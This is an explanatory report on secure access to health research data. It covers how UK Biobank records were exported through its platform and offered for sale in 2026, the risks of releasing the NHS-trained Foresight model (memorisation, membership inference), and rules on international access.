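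OpenSAFELY offsets part of the burden by sharing tools and code between studies. By January 2024, all 59 completed papers that used it had published their code, compared with less than 0.5 per cent of papers in medical research generally. The difference is mainly because OpenSAFELY requires researchers to publish their code, but later teams still benefit because they can reuse a definition of diabetes or asthma rather than write their own.

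Remote job systems therefore suit researchers who know roughly what they want to count. They are poorly suited to exploring an unfamiliar dataset, and sending code to a hosted AI model whose internals the researcher could not inspect would probably have the same limitation. A service could compromise by letting a few researchers explore a small sample on a desktop and then run the full analysis as a remote job. In the Pharmacy First study, which had 26 million patients, even a sample of one in a thousand would expose 26,000 people's records, but researchers would not see the rest.

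## UK Biobank data offered for sale in 2026

UK Biobank is a British charity that holds genetic, lifestyle and health data on about 500,000 volunteers recruited between 2006 and 2010. For 12 years it sent researchers individual records of the kind that OpenSAFELY does not let them see. In April 2026 it learned that people were offering some of its data for sale on Xianyu, Alibaba's consumer marketplace in China. By then it had moved most research onto an online platform. The implications for remote access therefore depend on whether the files came from researchers' old copies or were taken out through the platform.

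### From downloads to an online platform

The fullest account comes from an oversight committee of three trustees and two outside advisers, whose findings UK Biobank (2026) published in June. The charity was in effect investigating itself, although the committee also hired an independent risk expert.

From 2012, approved researchers downloaded the data to their own computers after UK Biobank had replaced names, addresses and NHS numbers with codes. Each institution signed a contract, the Material Transfer Agreement, promising to keep the data secure, not to share them, and to delete them when the three-year project ended. By mid-2024, more than 4,000 projects had received copies.

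In September 2021 UK Biobank opened its Research Analysis Platform, where researchers analyse the data on cloud servers in Britain. DNAnexus, the American company that built the platform, promised secure access "from anywhere in the world" in its press release *Innovative cloud-based research analysis platform launched to increase scale and accessibility* (2021). The volunteers' full genome sequences were too large to download, so researchers could use them only on the platform. They could still download most other data until August 2024, when UK Biobank made the platform the default for everything.

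After this change, about 3,000 projects kept the copies they already had, and about 1,200 of those projects were still running in April 2026. Roughly 700 institutions had never confirmed that they had deleted data from expired projects. Another 200 or so had exemptions from the ban on downloads.

Some researchers published their copies by accident. Journals often require authors to share their code, and researchers can easily upload a data file to GitHub with it. Arab48's *تسريب بيانات مئات الآلاف من المتطوعين في مشروع الأبحاث الطبية البريطاني* (2026) summarised a press investigation from that March, which found one file with dated hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 volunteers. The journalists picked out one volunteer's record using only the person's month and year of birth and the details of an operation. UK Biobank replied that the volunteer had cooperated, and that it knew of no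 case in which outsiders had identified someone without such help. It had sent GitHub about 80 takedown notices in the second half of 2025.

### The listings on Xianyu

On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, e-mailed UK Biobank about a listing. Its staff found more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download for free, but three appeared to offer volunteers' records. UK Biobank notified the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, on 17 April and the government on 20 April.

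On 23 April, UK Biobank shut the platform, and a minister announced the incident to the House of Commons, saying that at least one dataset appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers (Murray, 2026, *Minister of State statement to the House of Commons*). The data could include age, month and year of birth, lifestyle habits and measurements from biological samples, according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach*.

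Alibaba removed the listings and told the government that it did not believe anyone had bought the data. However, a private sale might leave no trace on Xianyu, because the site carries advertisements but doesn't deliver data, and some sellers mentioned a cloud storage service. A contractor working for UK Biobank obtained an extract of volunteers' records from one listing. The lead researcher at a hospital under investigation also seems to have obtained a dataset from another seller.

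UK Biobank already paid a company to monitor the internet and the dark web for its data, but the company missed the listings. The independent expert thought the charity might never have known about them without the tip-off. Thefts could also have gone unnoticed at the British data services where Ritchie found a clean record, although those services check outputs, which would make a theft like this much harder.

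### How the files got out

In his April statement, Murray said he had asked UK Biobank to pause access until it could stop people from downloading data from the platform in this way again. He also told Parliament that three Chinese institutions had downloaded the data legitimately, according to The News' *UK health data of 500,000 people listed for sale in China* (2026), an AFP report. About six weeks later, the committee's report added that in two cases the person who exported the data had reportedly used someone else's account.

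The lead researcher at the Second Xiangya Hospital reported that a postgraduate had admitted exporting the data with a colleague's login and then advertising them. At Tongji Hospital, a temporary employee had done much the same through a registered researcher's account. UK Biobank had not approved either person to work on the project.

The remaining listing showed a screenshot with volunteers' codes from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset that the hospital obtained from the seller matched a different project, led from Shanghai. The committee could not explain how the screenshot came to be in the listing. It still recorded UK Biobank's belief that all three datasets had left through the platform after someone modified them.

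UK Biobank can trace a file to a project by comparing it with its own records, but this doesn't show how the file got out. The Second Xiangya project had also downloaded data in earlier years, so the match would fit either an export from the platform or a leak of an old copy. The evidence for an export is mainly what the two project leaders reported. They had some reason to blame a person outside the project, but no obvious reason to invent an export when a story about an old copy would have served them as well. The modification also fits an export, because before August 2024 nobody needed to alter a file to download it.

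The platform's logs might show how the data left. UK Biobank began reviewing logs going back to mid-2024 but warned that they might be incomplete. It does not seem to have published the results. On current evidence, two of the three sets probably left through the platform, and it is unclear how the third did.

In April ministers named Second Xiangya, Beijing Chao-Yang and Chao-Yang's collaborator, the China-Japan Union Hospital. By June UK Biobank had banned Tongji as well and was asking Soochow University to explain how a screenshot of data from the university's project had got into a Chinese company's training materials.

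### What users could take off the platform

After August 2024, the platform blocked downloads of any file that UK Biobank had supplied. Researchers still needed their tables and graphs for publication, so the platform let them download files they had made themselves. Nobody checked what was in these files. A user could open a table of volunteers' data, change a column, save it under a new name and download half a million records as a file she had made.

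Training and the contract forbade this, but no technical control prevented it. DNAnexus looked for unusual downloads and reported them to UK Biobank, but only after they had happened.

The medical privacy campaign group medConfidential had already objected in *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (March 2026) that UK Biobank claimed to run a trusted research environment "seemingly without output checking". The ONS, the Census Bureau and OpenSAFELY already checked outputs routinely.

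UK Biobank also knew about the gap. In 2025 it had agreed with NHS England and the government to keep GP records off the platform until it could check outputs, and in February 2026 it invited bids to build an automated system for those checks. It had therefore accepted that GP records needed this protection, but it left hospital diagnoses without it.

The likely reason is cost. UK Biobank estimated that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. CASD needs only about two, but it has far fewer users than UK Biobank, which e-mailed 28,582 researchers when it closed the platform. Waiting for software was understandable, but UK Biobank could have capped download sizes in the meantime. A crude limit would have inconvenienced some researchers and probably stopped anyone from taking the whole table in one file.

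### How the airlock works

UK Biobank calls the new control an Output Checking System, or airlock. When a researcher asks to take a file out, the system holds it until a check is complete. The system consists of a framework, which receives the files and carries out the decision, and a "decision engine", which uses machine learning to look for volunteers' records so that staff have fewer files to read.

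The committee wrote that with either a manual or an automated check, the incident "should no longer be possible". This is probably right for a table with one row per volunteer, since a person or a simple program would notice half a million rows. The airlock will be less reliable against someone who splits the data into small files or hides them in a graph. Limits on file size help. If UK Biobank adopted OpenSAFELY's maximum of 5,000 rows per file, copying one table covering every volunteer would take 100 requests, which ought to look suspicious.

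Trained AI models are a harder case, because they can sometimes reproduce the records they were trained on. The committee wanted UK Biobank to speed up its review of this risk.

### A reopening that kept slipping

UK Biobank first told researchers to expect the platform back in early May. In the summer its chief executive, Collins, wrote in *UKB-RAP* (2026) that access would return in phases from September. Researchers were still asking for news in mid-September. On 22 October Collins announced that an outside security company had found the platform secure, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026). Caixin reported on 13 November that UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that control the health data. In *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), the University of Manchester invited users to a meeting on 16 December to discuss the staged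 reopening.

Under the plan, researchers who return can run analyses but cannot take anything out at first. UK Biobank will then check a limited number of files by hand. It hopes to have the automated check by early 2027, though the committee's more detailed timetable schedules the decision engine for completion between April and June.

Other limits apply from the start. Researchers can use the platform only if they and their institutions have completed their training, filed annual reports and deleted data from finished projects. UK Biobank also plans to block uploads from untrusted sources, according to its *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*. Users must log in with two-factor authentication, and the system disconnects them after 15 minutes of inactivity, according to SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach*. Some researchers remain barred because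 they have not removed volunteers' data from their private code repositories.

The closure cut off more than 20,000 researchers for over six months, and some told UK Biobank they would miss deadlines for theses and funded projects. UK Biobank promised to extend every project by six months. A slow manual check starting in 2024 would have annoyed the same researchers but let them keep working.

By 22 May, only 158 volunteers had confirmed that they were withdrawing, about one in 2,700 of those UK Biobank could contact. Earlier press coverage of Chinese researchers' access to the data had led to 166 withdrawals. Statistics Denmark once feared that bad publicity could do irreparable damage, but so far this case gives that fear little support. People who stay in a study may still be unhappy about it, though, and the figures don't show how many would now refuse to join a new one. The bodies that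 supply health records had more immediate power than the volunteers, because the platform could not reopen without their approval.

### The guidance on genomic data

On 2 July 2026 the Department of Health and Social Care published *Safeguarding UK human genomic data*, guidance for government-funded organisations that hold such data. It covers how these organisations should decide who gets access and how approved users should reach the data, including the cyber and personnel security rules that already apply. UK Biobank presumably falls under it, since its funders include the Medical Research Council and the National Institute for Health and Care Research.

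Under the guidance, major holders are expected to use secure data environments, the NHS's name for trusted research environments, with protective measures based on the Five Safes, according to the Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). This favours access through platforms over downloads, but it doesn't suggest that researchers must travel to a physical room.

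The guidance sets out some of the main issues a holder should consider when deciding on an application from outside the UK. The Health Research Authority describes these provisions as controls on international access. They seem to leave the decision to the holder rather than ban foreign researchers outright.

UK Biobank's requirements for access had been fairly undemanding. An institution needed a record of genuine health research and had to be in a country that followed international regulations and was not under British, American or EU sanctions. Volunteers had agreed to let researchers use their data on equal terms wherever the researchers worked, and there was a meeting in Beijing in 2019 to encourage Chinese researchers to apply. *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe*, from Our Future Health, another large British health study, describes a review of the researcher's country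 as well as an airlock. A country review might have kept these hospitals out, but it would not stop a temporary employee in Britain from using a borrowed login.

### Copies, remote access or vetting

UK Biobank's distribution of too many copies around the world is a convincing explanation for the files on GitHub. As the committee pointed out, researchers can't upload data with their code if they have no data on their own computers. UK Biobank also cannot recall a copy. It can ask an institution to confirm that it has deleted one, and the contract lets it audit the deletion, but an audit could miss a copy kept elsewhere. However, the evidence suggests that at least two of the Xianyu datasets came from the platform, so deleting every old download would probably not have prevented those listings.

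Others saw a failure of vetting. The Next Web called the incident "a contract violation by trusted researchers", but if what the hospitals said is true, UK Biobank had never approved the people who took the data. More careful checks on registered researchers would not have caught someone else using a registered researcher's account. Such checks might have excluded hospitals that let staff share logins, though this would be difficult to learn from an application form.

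Vetting also becomes less reliable as the number of users grows. If, for example, only one in 10,000 researchers were willing to sell the data, there would still be about three, on average, among 28,582 researchers. The threat of punishment may deter some of them, but much less if they live abroad. The Information Commissioner's Office has opened a criminal inquiry into whether a third party broke British data protection law, and it may struggle to reach suspects in China.

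The case against remote access is stronger when it comes to checking who is using an account. UK Biobank could not see who was using each one, and in the two cases with an explanation, it was someone other than the account holder. It is unclear whether the account holders lent their logins or somebody took them. Two-factor login would not stop an account holder from passing the code to a colleague.

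The lack of an output check still seems to be the most important cause. A check would have stopped the table whether the person exporting it was an impostor or an approved researcher, in Changsha or in Stockport. tportal's *Zdravstveni podaci pola milijuna Britanaca ponuđeni na prodaju na kineskoj Alibabi* quoted a privacy expert who called the lack of a technical block an extraordinary failure. That seems fair, since other services had been reviewing outputs for years. The incident is good evidence against remote access with unchecked exports, but only weak evidence against the remote desktops at the ONS or CASD.

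### What a safe room would have changed

A safe room with an identity check at the door would probably have stopped both people from using borrowed logins. CASD's fingerprint reader would also have made borrowing harder.

A safe room alone would not have prevented the export. Its terminals would have connected to the same servers, as they do in the American research data centres. If the platform still released any file a user had made, a dishonest researcher could have exported the table from the room and collected it elsewhere. A room would also have done nothing about the old copies.

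With an output check but no safe room, a thief could take only what she could copy from the screen. At 50 rows a screen, photographing a single set of columns for 500,000 volunteers would take 10,000 pictures. Copying model weights this way would be even harder because they are much larger. But one picture would be enough to take the record of a particular politician or neighbour, and a supervised room would give some protection against that.

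Safe rooms would also have excluded much of the research, because UK Biobank's users are spread around the world and most would have had no suitable room within reach. For them, the practical alternative to remote access was downloading the data, and about 700 institutions that had done so could not or would not confirm that they had deleted their copies.

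## Foresight and the export of trained models from secure data environments

UK Biobank designed its airlock to stop files that contain volunteers' records. A trained AI model is harder to check, because any records it has retained won't appear as a recognisable table. The largest British case is Foresight, a model that researchers at University College London and King's College London trained on the medical histories of about 57 million people in England. They trained it inside NHS England's secure data environment (SDE), where it remains.

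### How the researchers trained Foresight

Foresight learns to predict the next event in a patient's medical history, such as a diagnosis, an operation or a prescription, much as a language model such as ChatGPT learns to predict the next word in a text. It gives a probability to each of the roughly 40,000 codes in its vocabulary. Researchers can pick an event according to these probabilities, add it to the history and repeat the process to produce one possible future for the patient. If 80 out of 1,000 generated futures include a heart attack within a year, the estimated risk is 8 per cent.

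The training data covered more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. The developers have also published totals of about 8 billion events for 57 million people, in Ellershaw's (2025) slide presentation *Foresight*, and 13 billion events for 51 million people, in *Foresight-SDE*, a poster by Ellershaw, Tomlinson and colleagues. The team trained several versions, which may explain the difference. The slides mention eight source datasets, but the project's public register entry, HDR UK's *CCU078*, lists 29 that the project accessed, including maternity and mental health service records. The team probably trained the model on only some of them.

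Foresight has 243 million parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Ball (2025), in the Observer article *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients*, described it as using Llama 2, a language model from Meta. The slides show that the team used Llama's design but started training from random numbers, so the weights contain nothing that Meta's model had learned, and anything they retain comes from patients' records.

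Only approved researchers could use the model, and only inside the SDE. The data sharing agreement for the records also covered the model and its predictions, and limited the work to COVID-19. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied the computing power, but NHS England states that neither company can see the data, the model or its outputs.

### Why NHS England paused the project

The universities announced Foresight in May 2025, and King's College London stressed that the model and the data were under strict NHS control. But the data included GP records that NHS England had collected for COVID-19 research. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported that the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners had not known anyone was using these records to train an AI model.

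On 29 May the committee recommended that NHS England refer itself to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) and pause the project in the meantime. NHS England agreed to the pause, and its data protection office began a review, according to the June minutes of its data advisory group (NHS England, 2025). The research team could not start new projects under the same agreement.

The dispute was therefore about permission to use the records, and there seems to be no report that Foresight has revealed anything about a patient. The developers did register it as a study of the pandemic, and they planned to test its predictions of COVID-19's direct and indirect effects. But they also promised in the register entry "a single model for all diseases in all individuals", with possible uses in screening and simulated clinical trials. GPs who had supplied records for COVID-19 research could reasonably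 have expected to be asked first.

The campaign group medConfidential made a broader complaint to the ICO. In *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), the group argued that Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the institute that arranged the researchers' access, had itself in effect approved the project. The group found no sign that NHS England's independent advisers had reviewed Foresight, and wrote that the team had not assessed how to prove that the model contained no personal data. But it accepted that the model was in a locked folder under NHS England's control, and that the team could have done the project safely by following the agreed process.

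The result of the ICO's inquiry is known only from the campaigners. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study* reports that the ICO accepted NHS England's view that this was a COVID-19 project and held NHS England, not HDR UK, responsible for the data. The ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone requested it, according to the ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). NHS England's advisers also heard an update that August in a confidential session, according to minutes from NHS England (2025).

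In July 2026 NHS England's case study still described the project as paused. The developers published a preprint the following month. In the passage that medConfidential quotes, they explain that they had calculated overall performance measures before the pause but had not yet asked to export them. Outsiders therefore have no checked results on how well the model predicts anything, although NHS England claims in the case study that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". medConfidential reasonably asked what this claim was based on. The developers may have had good reasons for their optimism, but nobody outside the SDE can check them.

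The same article reports that a new government direction in 2026 authorised wider use of the pandemic GP records. This might eventually resolve the GPs' objection, but it would not settle whether the trained model could safely leave the SDE.

### Why nobody can check a model by reading it

An output checker can see what each number in a table counts and how many patients it covers, but cannot interpret a single parameter in Foresight this way, because each parameter contributes to many predictions in combination with millions of others. Reading the parameters one by one would take nearly eight years at one per second and would not show what the model had retained.

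Services have recognised this problem for some time. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) concluded that existing output-checking rules did not deal satisfactorily with trained models. In a later study, Kavianpour and colleagues found that British services lacked the understanding and tools to check these models. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) cites that study and adds that the ICO recognises the risk but offers general advice rather than practical tools.

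The main worry is memorisation, in which a model retains details of a particular record as well as general patterns. Memorisation is more likely when a record is unusual or appears repeatedly in the training data.

Foresight's size limits how much it could memorise. The model has about four parameters for each person, or roughly 136 bits if each parameter is a 32-bit number. Identifying one of 40,000 possible events takes about 15 bits, so the model has room for roughly nine events per person, while the average history contains about 175. Even allowing for some compression, it can't hold everyone's history. But the same capacity could hold nearly 3 million complete histories, so in principle the model could retain some people's in full and almost nothing specific about anyone else.

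People with rare diseases are probably most at risk. One reason NHS England gives for training on the whole population is better coverage of rare diseases and minority groups, but an unusual medical history is also easier to recognise, and the model is more likely to memorise it.

Removing names gives limited protection. Bryan Williams of the British Heart Foundation, whose data science centre supported the project, called the data anonymous. medConfidential replied that the dates a mother gave birth to three children are almost certainly unique, and that they link to every other diagnosis in her record. Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, acknowledged that nobody could completely rule out a person being spotted in such rich data, according to ZME Science.

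Suppose a neighbour who knows when the woman gave birth enters those events into Foresight and has it continue the history. If it gives diabetes a high probability, that may only reflect how common diabetes is among similar women. To check whether the model has memorised her record, a tester would train a second model without it. If the first model gives a rare diagnosis a probability of 90 per cent and the second gives it 0.1 per cent, the first has almost certainly retained something about her. Foresight may be less vulnerable to this attack than the records themselves, because the slides describe a limited set of codes for time, which could make the dates less precise.

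### Membership inference

Membership inference is an attempt to work out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. It relies on models often predicting records in that data slightly better than similar records outside it.

A service could test a model on 1,000 patients from the training data and 1,000 similar patients whom the researchers left out. It would measure how well the model predicts each patient's history and guess that anyone who scores above a cut-off was in the training data. If 600 of the patients in the training data and 400 of the others score above the cut-off, the guess is right 60 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the model reveals a little about who was in its training data.

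Suppose the service raises the cut-off until only 11 patients score above it, and ten of them were in the training data. Across all 2,000 patients, the guesses are right only 50.5 per cent of the time. But someone who guesses only about the 11 high scorers would be right about ten of them. A model can therefore pass a test of average accuracy and still expose a few people, so the service also needs to check the accuracy of the most confident guesses.

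The privacy risk of revealing that someone's records were used to train a model depends on who else is in the data. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a person was in the training data learns that the person has HIV. Foresight's data cover nearly everyone in England, so showing that someone is included would reveal very little. A successful membership test on Foresight would be more useful as a warning that the model has retained individual records, which an attacker might then try to extract.

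Researchers can limit this leakage during training with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no one person's record can change the result much. A setting called ε (epsilon) determines how strong the protection is. In the strictest form of differential privacy, an attacker's chance of flagging someone who was in the training data is at most e^ε times the chance of flagging someone who was not, where e is about 2.72. If ε is 1 and the attacker wrongly flags one in every 1,000 people who were not in the training data, they could correctly flag, on average, at most 2.7 of the 1,000 patients who were, rather than ten.

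The noise usually makes the model less accurate, particularly for small groups. It would therefore weaken Foresight's predictions most for patients with rare diseases, the same patients it would protect. The developers' slides do not mention using such noise.

### GRAIMATTER and SACRO-ML

In 2022 GRAIMATTER, a project by British specialists in machine learning, data security and law, published recommendations for services that receive requests from researchers to release trained models. It advised them to plan for the release from the start of a project, test the model with simulated attacks, and use legal agreements to control what recipients do with it. Planning early is sensible because some decisions are difficult to reverse. For example, if researchers train a model on data from every available patient, the service cannot run a membership test because it has no other patients to compare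 them with.

SACRO-ML is free software for running such tests. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes one part that simulates various attacks on a finished model and measures how much they reveal. The software also supports checks before training, which can save researchers from spending time and money on a model that the service would probably refuse to release. The paper argues that researchers should get information on risk as part of their normal work, so that checking doesn't add delay at the end.

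Some models are simple enough to check directly. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions until each reaches an end point, or leaf. If only one patient reaches a leaf, the prediction there is that patient's outcome, much like a table cell with a count of one. A service can require at least ten patients in every leaf. Other models, such as those that compare a new patient with the nearest matches in the training data, have to store the training records, so exporting one amounts to exporting the dataset.

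The service would have to rely on simulated attacks to assess Foresight, because the model is less transparent than a decision tree and less obviously unsafe than a stored dataset. The most informative attacks compare the model with others trained on different selections of patients. Training Foresight took four days on eight graphics processors, according to Ellershaw, so training 64 comparison models on the same processors would take 256 days. A tester could use smaller models or fewer of them, but the result would be less certain.

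Britain also seems to have no agreed pass mark for these tests. The service and the data owner have to decide how many exposed patients would be too many, which should depend on what an attacker could learn about them. Even a good result covers only the attacks that the testers tried. A better attack may appear later, and a model that thousands of people have downloaded cannot be recalled.

Simulated attacks are also poor at catching deliberate theft. Someone inside the environment could hide records in the last few digits of the parameters, where they would barely affect the model's predictions. Using 8 of the 32 bits in each of Foresight's parameters would provide about 243 megabytes, enough for nearly 700,000 average histories at two bytes per event, without dates. A membership test would probably find nothing unusual. The service could destroy the hidden records by rounding every parameter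 before release, which takes little computation and usually does little harm to the model.

### Processors, software and imported models

Secure environments were mostly built for statistical work, and training a large model in one is difficult even if nobody wants to export it. Ellershaw and colleagues wrote that getting data and computing power in the same place had been a bottleneck, and that theirs was the first cluster of several graphics processors in NHS England's SDE. Foresight's final training run used only 768 processor-hours, very little by the standards of commercial language models, so the obstacle was having suitable processors inside the SDE at all.

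Secure environments block the internet access that researchers normally use to download software. This is another difficulty for machine learning projects, which commonly use dozens of free packages that change every few weeks. The service can keep its own copies of approved packages, but staff then have to update them and check them for malicious code, which could hide records in a model that the researchers later ask to export.

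Researchers often want to start from a model that someone else has already trained, because this takes less data and computing power. Some common model file formats can run code when a user opens them, so a service should treat these files as programs, which CASD refuses to import. Safer formats contain only numbers. Foresight's developers avoided the issue by starting from random parameters, which was practical because the model's vocabulary consists mainly of medical codes. They hope to add clinicians' notes, for which an existing language model would be much more useful.

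Adding notes would also increase the risk of memorisation. A note may mention a patient's job, a relative's name or an unusual accident, and automatic tools for removing such details sometimes miss them.

### Export, licence or queries

The strongest argument for exporting models is that other scientists need to check them. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* states that researchers can't reproduce results if trained models can't be exported. This is true for anyone who can't enter the environment, but a service could let independent researchers in to test the model there. They could run it on patients the developers left out and export only a table of results. This would answer medConfidential's question about Foresight's benefits without releasing the weights.

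medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) goes further and argues that the model never needs to leave. Researchers can test it inside and export what they learn, such as which patients benefit from a particular drug. Doctors can understand and challenge a finding of this kind, and it contains no patient's record. The argument works well for research that aims at a general finding. It works less well for a model whose purpose is to estimate an individual's risk of some 1,500 diseases from her whole history, because no short list of findings could replace it.

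To use the model for individual patients, NHS England would have to either send it to hospitals or let them query it in the SDE. If hospitals queried it, they would send in a patient's history and receive a risk estimate. NHS England could log every request, limit how many each user makes, round the probabilities and withdraw access after misuse. It would have to automate most of these controls, since a doctor can't wait several days for two people to check a prediction.

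Limiting users to queries does not remove the privacy risk, because membership inference often needs only a model's predictions. The neighbour in the earlier example did not need the weights. But an attacker with a copy of the model can make unlimited attempts in private and examine the parameters directly, while one who has to send queries leaves a record and can be cut off.

An export licence could forbid recipients to attack the model or pass it on. But, as with UK Biobank's contracts, the issuer cannot see what happens to a copy. A licence is more convincing when the recipient is another secure environment. The Foresight team wants to test the model in other nations, and could do so by moving the weights to an environment in Wales or Scotland without giving anyone a copy to take away. medConfidential reports that HDR UK has asked to move its work to the Welsh service, and objects that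 HDR UK is looking for a more compliant host. NHS England could partly meet this objection by imposing its own conditions on any environment that receives the model.

Exporting a small decision tree after testing is reasonable if every leaf contains enough patients, and keeping it inside would mostly inconvenience other researchers. Foresight should stay inside its secure environment for now. Its training data cover nearly a whole country, thorough tests would be expensive, and nobody has yet published evidence of a benefit that would justify the risk of releasing it. NHS England's advisers have since suggested that applications should state when a project will create a model, according to minutes quoted by medConfidential. That would at least allow GPs and other data owners to object before training starts, when refusing is much easier.

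## Access from another country

A researcher in Lyon who opens a remote desktop session on a server in Colchester sees a picture of the screen, as a colleague in Leeds would, and the files stay in Britain. Yet in 2024 Ritchie found that few British services formally allowed remote or home access from overseas, except in specific cases. Most services agreed that the researcher's institution would probably have to be in a country with data protection law similar to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Ritchie recommended that the ESRC investigate why international access was so limited.

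Researchers may want to use data held in another country because they have changed jobs, work with colleagues there or are comparing one country's records with another's. Others need a kind of data that their own country doesn't collect.

### Data centres that host each other's terminals

France's CASD lets researchers connect from elsewhere in the EU and, under specific conditions, from North America (Silberman, 2024, *Towards a European Infrastructure of RDCs*). The German employment agency's research institute, IAB, and Britain's UK Data Service let researchers work only on site or from within the country. GESIS, a German social science institute, required researchers to visit its own rooms.

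These services founded the International Data Access Network (IDAN) with CASD and others in 2018. Each partner sets aside a safe room where the others can install terminals for their own data. The partners sign contracts with each other and agree on how secure the rooms must be. Each service still approves its own users, runs its own servers and checks its own outputs, so it only has to trust the host with the room.

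Suppose an economist in Paris wants to compare French and German wages. She applies to the IAB for permission, then books its terminal in CASD's room in Malakoff, just outside the city. According to CASD's *European Network*, she may not bring a phone or laptop into the room, send messages or take notes. She can prepare her code in her own office through the IAB's job system, but must submit it three working days before her visit. The room also has an SD-Box for projects that combine French data with a partner's.

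She can therefore examine both countries' records in one afternoon without going to Nuremberg. But the records remain on separate servers, so she presumably can't merge them into one dataset and would have to run the same analysis on each, then compare the results. According to Silberman, researchers would ideally be able to pool and link data, but the partners decided the full system would take too long because of legal, technical and financial obstacles. An earlier European project piloted a shared secure system between 2011 and 2015, but the European Commission did not follow it up.

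By October 2024 the partners had installed terminals at four centres in France, Germany and Britain. Statistics Netherlands could not complete the arrangement because it had no safe room and no mandate to host other services' terminals, although it already allowed remote access across borders. The ONS could not complete it either, as it was still setting up remote access within Britain. Outside Europe, the University of Michigan has offered access to IAB data since 2011 and later added a CASD terminal.

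Germany's IAB allows its records to appear on a screen in France, but only in a room that a partner controls, so location alone can't explain its objection to foreign access. The partner can check on site who is using the terminal and enforce the rules. Researchers still have to travel to the room, but one based in Paris may only have to cross the city instead of going to another country.

### Employer, residence or location

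Statistics Denmark authorises institutions in Denmark, and a foreign researcher generally has to join a project through one of them. This fits its older policy of holding the institution responsible for its researchers. If a visiting researcher breaks the rules, the office can penalise the Danish institution even after she has gone home.

The U.S. Census Bureau requires researchers who use its confidential data to live and work in the United States. So an American professor who spends a month in Paris can't continue her work there, even though her employer, oath and research haven't changed.

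British services mostly restrict where researchers may connect from. This can be inconvenient for a researcher at a conference abroad, and some services have not made clear whether she may connect from there. Ritchie wanted the services to publish their rules on temporary work overseas.

A rule about the employer is easier to check than a rule about the session, because the service has a contract with the employer but often can't tell where the researcher is. The employer rule is less useful against someone looking over the researcher's shoulder, though neither rule can stop this. Using both rules would give the service more control but exclude many legitimate international teams.

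### When viewing counts as a transfer

Under the GDPR, remote viewing of data from another country can count as an international transfer even if no file moves. In its 2023 guidelines on international transfers, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, defined a transfer by three conditions: the GDPR applies to the sender's handling of the data, the sender discloses the data or otherwise makes them available to another organisation, and that organisation is in a country outside the European Economic Area. Statistics Denmark once took the view that showing records on a remote screen was not formally a disclosure, but that argument is much harder to make under the GDPR when the viewer works for an organisation outside Europe.

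In the Board's example, an employee of a Polish company travels to India and opens the company's database from there. This is not a transfer, because the employee is part of the company and nobody has made the data available to another organisation. It would be a transfer if a researcher at an Indian university opened the same database for her university's project. The legal distinction therefore depends on the researcher's employer, although the security risk depends more on her location. A visiting researcher with one employer in Denmark and another abroad would be harder to classify.

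The European Commission has decided that some countries, including Britain and Japan, protect personal data adequately, and EU law generally allows organisations to transfer data there without further safeguards. For transfers to other countries, organisations usually sign standard contract clauses and assess whether the authorities there could obtain the data. The Commission's decision on the United States covers only organisations in a certification scheme that most universities can't join, and its decision on Canada covers only commercial organisations. These gaps may partly explain why CASD attaches conditions to access from North America.

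### Penalties and pressure from foreign states

A service can cut off a foreign researcher's access as quickly as a domestic one's, but prosecuting her is much harder. Extradition treaties typically require that the act be a crime in both countries and serious enough to justify the procedure, and few governments would seek extradition over a careless disclosure. The two-year maximum sentence in Britain's Digital Economy Act may therefore do little to deter a researcher who has never lived there.

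Sanctions by an employer or a local data service are a partial substitute for legal penalties. If a French economist misuses German data in the Malakoff room, CASD can refuse her entry. She may care more about this than about a German court, particularly if she also depends on French data. But a data service has no such local partner in most countries, and a researcher who has finished her project has less to lose.

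A foreign state could also compel a researcher to help it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. Officials could tell a researcher to log in while they watched, and her contract and good character might not protect the data. Output checking would not stop them from looking up a particular person on the screen.

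A rule about location only partly addresses this risk, because a state can put pressure on a researcher in Britain through her family in her home country, and an official can be bribed or threatened in any country. The Chinese hospitals' reports about the UK Biobank data also do not suggest that a state was involved.

### Rules against particular countries

American policy has moved towards restricting access by country. The Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive personal data, which took effect in April 2025, covers China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, as well as many people and companies connected with them. The rule counts the ability to read or view data as access, so an American company can't avoid it by keeping the data on its own server and offering a remote desktop.

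The rule applies to genomic data on more than 100 Americans and to health data on more than 10,000, even with names removed. It prohibits covered deals that would give access to bulk genomic data. An employee or contractor covered by the rule can use some other kinds of data if the company meets federal security requirements. The rule mainly covers commercial dealings, such as sales, licences and employment contracts, and exempts federally funded research. An unpaid academic collaboration may therefore fall outside it.

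The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, closed part of that gap in the same month by barring institutions in the same six countries from its controlled-access data repositories. These repositories hold genetic and health records from many NIH-funded studies. Because the ban depends on where an institution is located, it excludes a cancer researcher in Shanghai with a spotless record but not a dishonest one in Ohio.

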